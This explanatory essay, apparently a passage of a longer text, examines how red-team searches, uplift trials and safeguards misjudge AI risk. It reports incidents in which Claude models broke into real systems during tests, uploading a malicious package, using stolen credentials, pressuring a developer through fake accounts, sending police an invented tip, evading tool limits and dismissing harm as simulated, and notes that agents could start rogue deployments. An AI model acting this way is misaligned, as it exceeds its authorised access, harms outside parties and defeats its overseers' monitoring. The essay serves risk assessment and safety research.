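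Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has capability thresholds, including for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, and it commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The August report's argument about misalignment combines capability, propensity and safeguards: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

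A model can pass a threshold without posing a high risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the August report's section on automated AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

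Some company commitments concern what people can do with a model's help. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making biological threats, and Anthropic's pledge to identify models that could "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novices could have managed without the model. A search over inputs can't show whether a model meets these descriptions, because it measures outputs, not what people do with them. Vaccaro and colleagues add that the companies use such different tasks and criteria that their results can't be compared.

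### Inputs and safeguards

A search overstates risk if it uses inputs that attackers can't supply, which for most hosted chatbots include soft prompts and edited activations. Even when people can supply a suitable input, they may not find it, as Vafa and colleagues' picture-matching tests showed.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a destructive-action rate of 18% to 25% in coding tasks that used prefilling, where the tester writes the start of the model's reply. Chat apps don't normally let users do this, but a coding agent might reach a similar state after a run of its own mistakes. Such a test can therefore reveal a real weakness while greatly exaggerating how often it matters.

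An input that contains the answer poses little risk, because whoever made it already had the answer. The risk is higher if the input gets the model to produce something its maker didn't know.

Developers often test a model with its safeguards off. This is reasonable for finding out what the model itself can do, but it overstates the risk from the complete product. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network, but the test environment was accidentally left connected to the internet, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic calculates that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and that the filters for autonomous actions in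 its coding product would have blocked two of them.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives the overall failure rate only if each figure takes the earlier failures into account. If a model complies with 10% of attacks, a filter misses 5% of the harmful answers and a monitor misses 10% of what remains, 1 attack in 2,000 gets through. The earlier failures matter because an argument that leads one model to do something harmful may also lead another model to approve it. In the most serious of the September incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the transcript, the monitor accepted that reasoning too.

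### What people can do with the output

Vaccaro and colleagues criticise red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful text appears. Such an exercise doesn't reveal whether anyone could use the text, or whether a web search would have served just as well. They propose comparing people who work with a model, people who work without it but with ordinary tools such as search engines, and the model working alone. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

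U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. The model's score alone helps show whether people contributed anything or merely passed on its answer.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Some could use language models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the people with language models finished the complete workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without.

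That gives an uplift ratio of about 0.8, but it is based on only nine successes, four in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8. People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

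Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials that could reliably detect a ratio of 5. The trial's results make an effect that large unlikely for novices using models from mid-2025. They do not rule out a doubling, which would matter if many people were trying. We can also infer little from them about people with laboratory training or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Other models from that period wrote good answers to hard biology questions, so a search for correct text would have found plenty. The trial suggests that getting correct text wasn't the main obstacle. Handling cells and liquids takes practice, and a novice may not know which of several mistakes ruined an experiment. The gap between having correct text and achieving the result could be much smaller for a cyberattack, because a model with the right tools can carry out the steps itself.

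The ratio also has weaknesses. It equals 5 whether a model raises someone's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, although the second change adds 100 times as many successes. When nobody in the unaided group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model enables something new. In a small trial, an infinite ratio may be weak evidence of this, because if none of 20 unaided people succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

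Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a safer task that resembles it. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on such a task predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results. A task that met this standard could still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check how well it predicts success at making a real weapon.

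### Failures that a search leaves out

The simplest way to understate risk is to treat a failed search as proof of safety. Anthropic's pre-release audits, for example, had not revealed misalignment as severe as the September incidents showed. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets, so a search over its usual tests could have continued indefinitely without finding the behaviour.

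The search for past incidents had a similar gap. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

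Task length matters too. Most searches over inputs in the research literature look at a single answer, often a short one. The runs in these incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 looked for ways to pay for a phone number, failed, found a disposable email service instead, and registered an account on PyPI, the site from which most Python software is installed. It then uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. No single answer would have shown that the model could complete this sequence or that it would do so.

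A search over inputs also understates what people can do with published weights, because they can retrain the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b. It used what it calls malicious fine-tuning, which is reinforcement learning meant to make the model as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The model had a web browser for the biology tasks and tools for running code for the hacking tasks.

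The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. It added at most slightly to the biological ability already available from other open models. In this human-bounding elicitation, OpenAI was an unusually strong stand-in for an attacker, because few attackers could match its researchers, data and computing power at reinforcement learning.

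The search bounded the risk well at the time of release, but the bound weakens as training methods improve, because the weights can't be recalled. Comparing the model with others that are already public measures only the risk that this release adds, and small increases over a series of releases could add up to a large one.

### Models that suspect a test

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better than it would in real use, but the September incidents suggest it can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a real simulation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing in about 30%. Both newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might do less harm if they believed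 the targets were real, so 30% could overestimate how often they would act harmfully in real use.

To test whether such statements explain the behaviour, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it recognised as real, and clues that the attack was unauthorised made it much less likely to continue. A tester who relied on what the models wrote about their situation would have misjudged Mythos 5 in particular, and Anthropic admits that its first account made this mistake.

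The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

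Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement would probably carry over to real use if it came from better training, but it might not if the models behaved better because they recognised the test. A lower rate of bad behaviour on the same test fits both explanations. Editing the signs that the model is being tested, as in the experiment with Mythos 5, could help separate them if the model doesn't recognise the edits.

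### Harm without an attacker

The models in these incidents had instructions to hack something. Other failures occur when nobody has asked for anything of the kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
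- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that, in one case, a model sent a police department an invented tip. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It still switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring would catch such behaviour.

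These cases show that the behaviour can happen without an adversarial search. They can't be used to calculate a propensity because, as Rijo points out, the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Anthropic's review was also still ongoing.

The estimated rate of break-ins depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The four break-ins described in September involved seven runs. That is about 1 in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts in the wider scan, but about 1 in 1.3 million of the 9.2 million that the first stage of the scan flagged for signs of internet access. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model little opportunity or reason to attack anyone, so their low rate doesn't show how it will behave when it has both. In the rebuilt scenario, Mythos 5 alone was willing to do severe harm in about 80% of runs,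 but that figure doesn't measure how often such situations arise.

For more common failures, monitoring can give a more useful rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, a billion outputs would contain 100,000 cases. Most might be trivial, as link shortening usually is, so estimating harm also requires measuring severity.

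In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to alignment training, which aims to lower the models' propensity for harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

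Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the case for safety depends on an upper bound on capability, and therefore on the assumptions that elicitation requires. That case will also weaken as models become more capable, even if their propensities stay the same.

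The margin may already be small. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. The risk of catastrophe could still be low, for example because starting a rogue deployment is much easier than keeping it going against a company that is looking for it.

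### One search result, two releases

Suppose a red team runs 10,000 queries on a language model and finds a text prompt that makes it write usable attack instructions in 40% of attempts. The developer could offer the model only through its own website or publish the weights. The invented figures below show how the same result can imply very different risks.

The expected number of extra attacks per year is

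N × c × s × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of people who try to misuse the model, c is the share who get it to comply, and s is the share of that group whose instructions get past all other safeguards. The chance that a person carries out the attack is p₁ with the instructions and p₀ without them. If p₁ is 2% and p₀ is 0.5%, the instructions add 1.5 percentage points.

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
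|---|---|---|
| People who try, per year | 200 | 200 |
| Share who get the model to comply | 10% | 90% |
| Share of those who get past other safeguards | 5% | 100% |
| People who get usable instructions | 1 | 180 |
| Extra attacks per year | 0.015 | 2.7 |

The hosted model leads to about one extra attack every 67 years, and the open model to nearly three a year. The prompt's 40% success rate hardly affects either figure, because someone who has the prompt and tries it five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. For the hosted model, the number of queries needed to find the prompt matters more, since most attackers would give up or lose their accounts long before reaching 10,000. Attackers with open weights don't need the prompt, because they can train the refusals away.

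If the red team had found nothing, the developer might reasonably lower the 10% for the hosted model, but the 90% for open weights should stay the same unless fine-tuning had also failed. If an uplift trial showed that the instructions add only 0.15 percentage points, both risk estimates would fall by a factor of ten.

The hosted figure could also rise if someone publishes the prompt. If 90% of attackers can then get the model to comply, the figure rises to 0.135 attacks a year. If the prompt also gets past the filters half the time, it reaches 1.35, half the figure for open weights. The developer can respond by blocking the prompt, so the higher rate might last only a few days.

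The hosted figure also holds only if the weights stay secret. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals and publishes them, and that the open-weight rate then applies for a year. This adds 0.027 expected attacks for each year of hosting, almost twice the number expected from misuse through the website.
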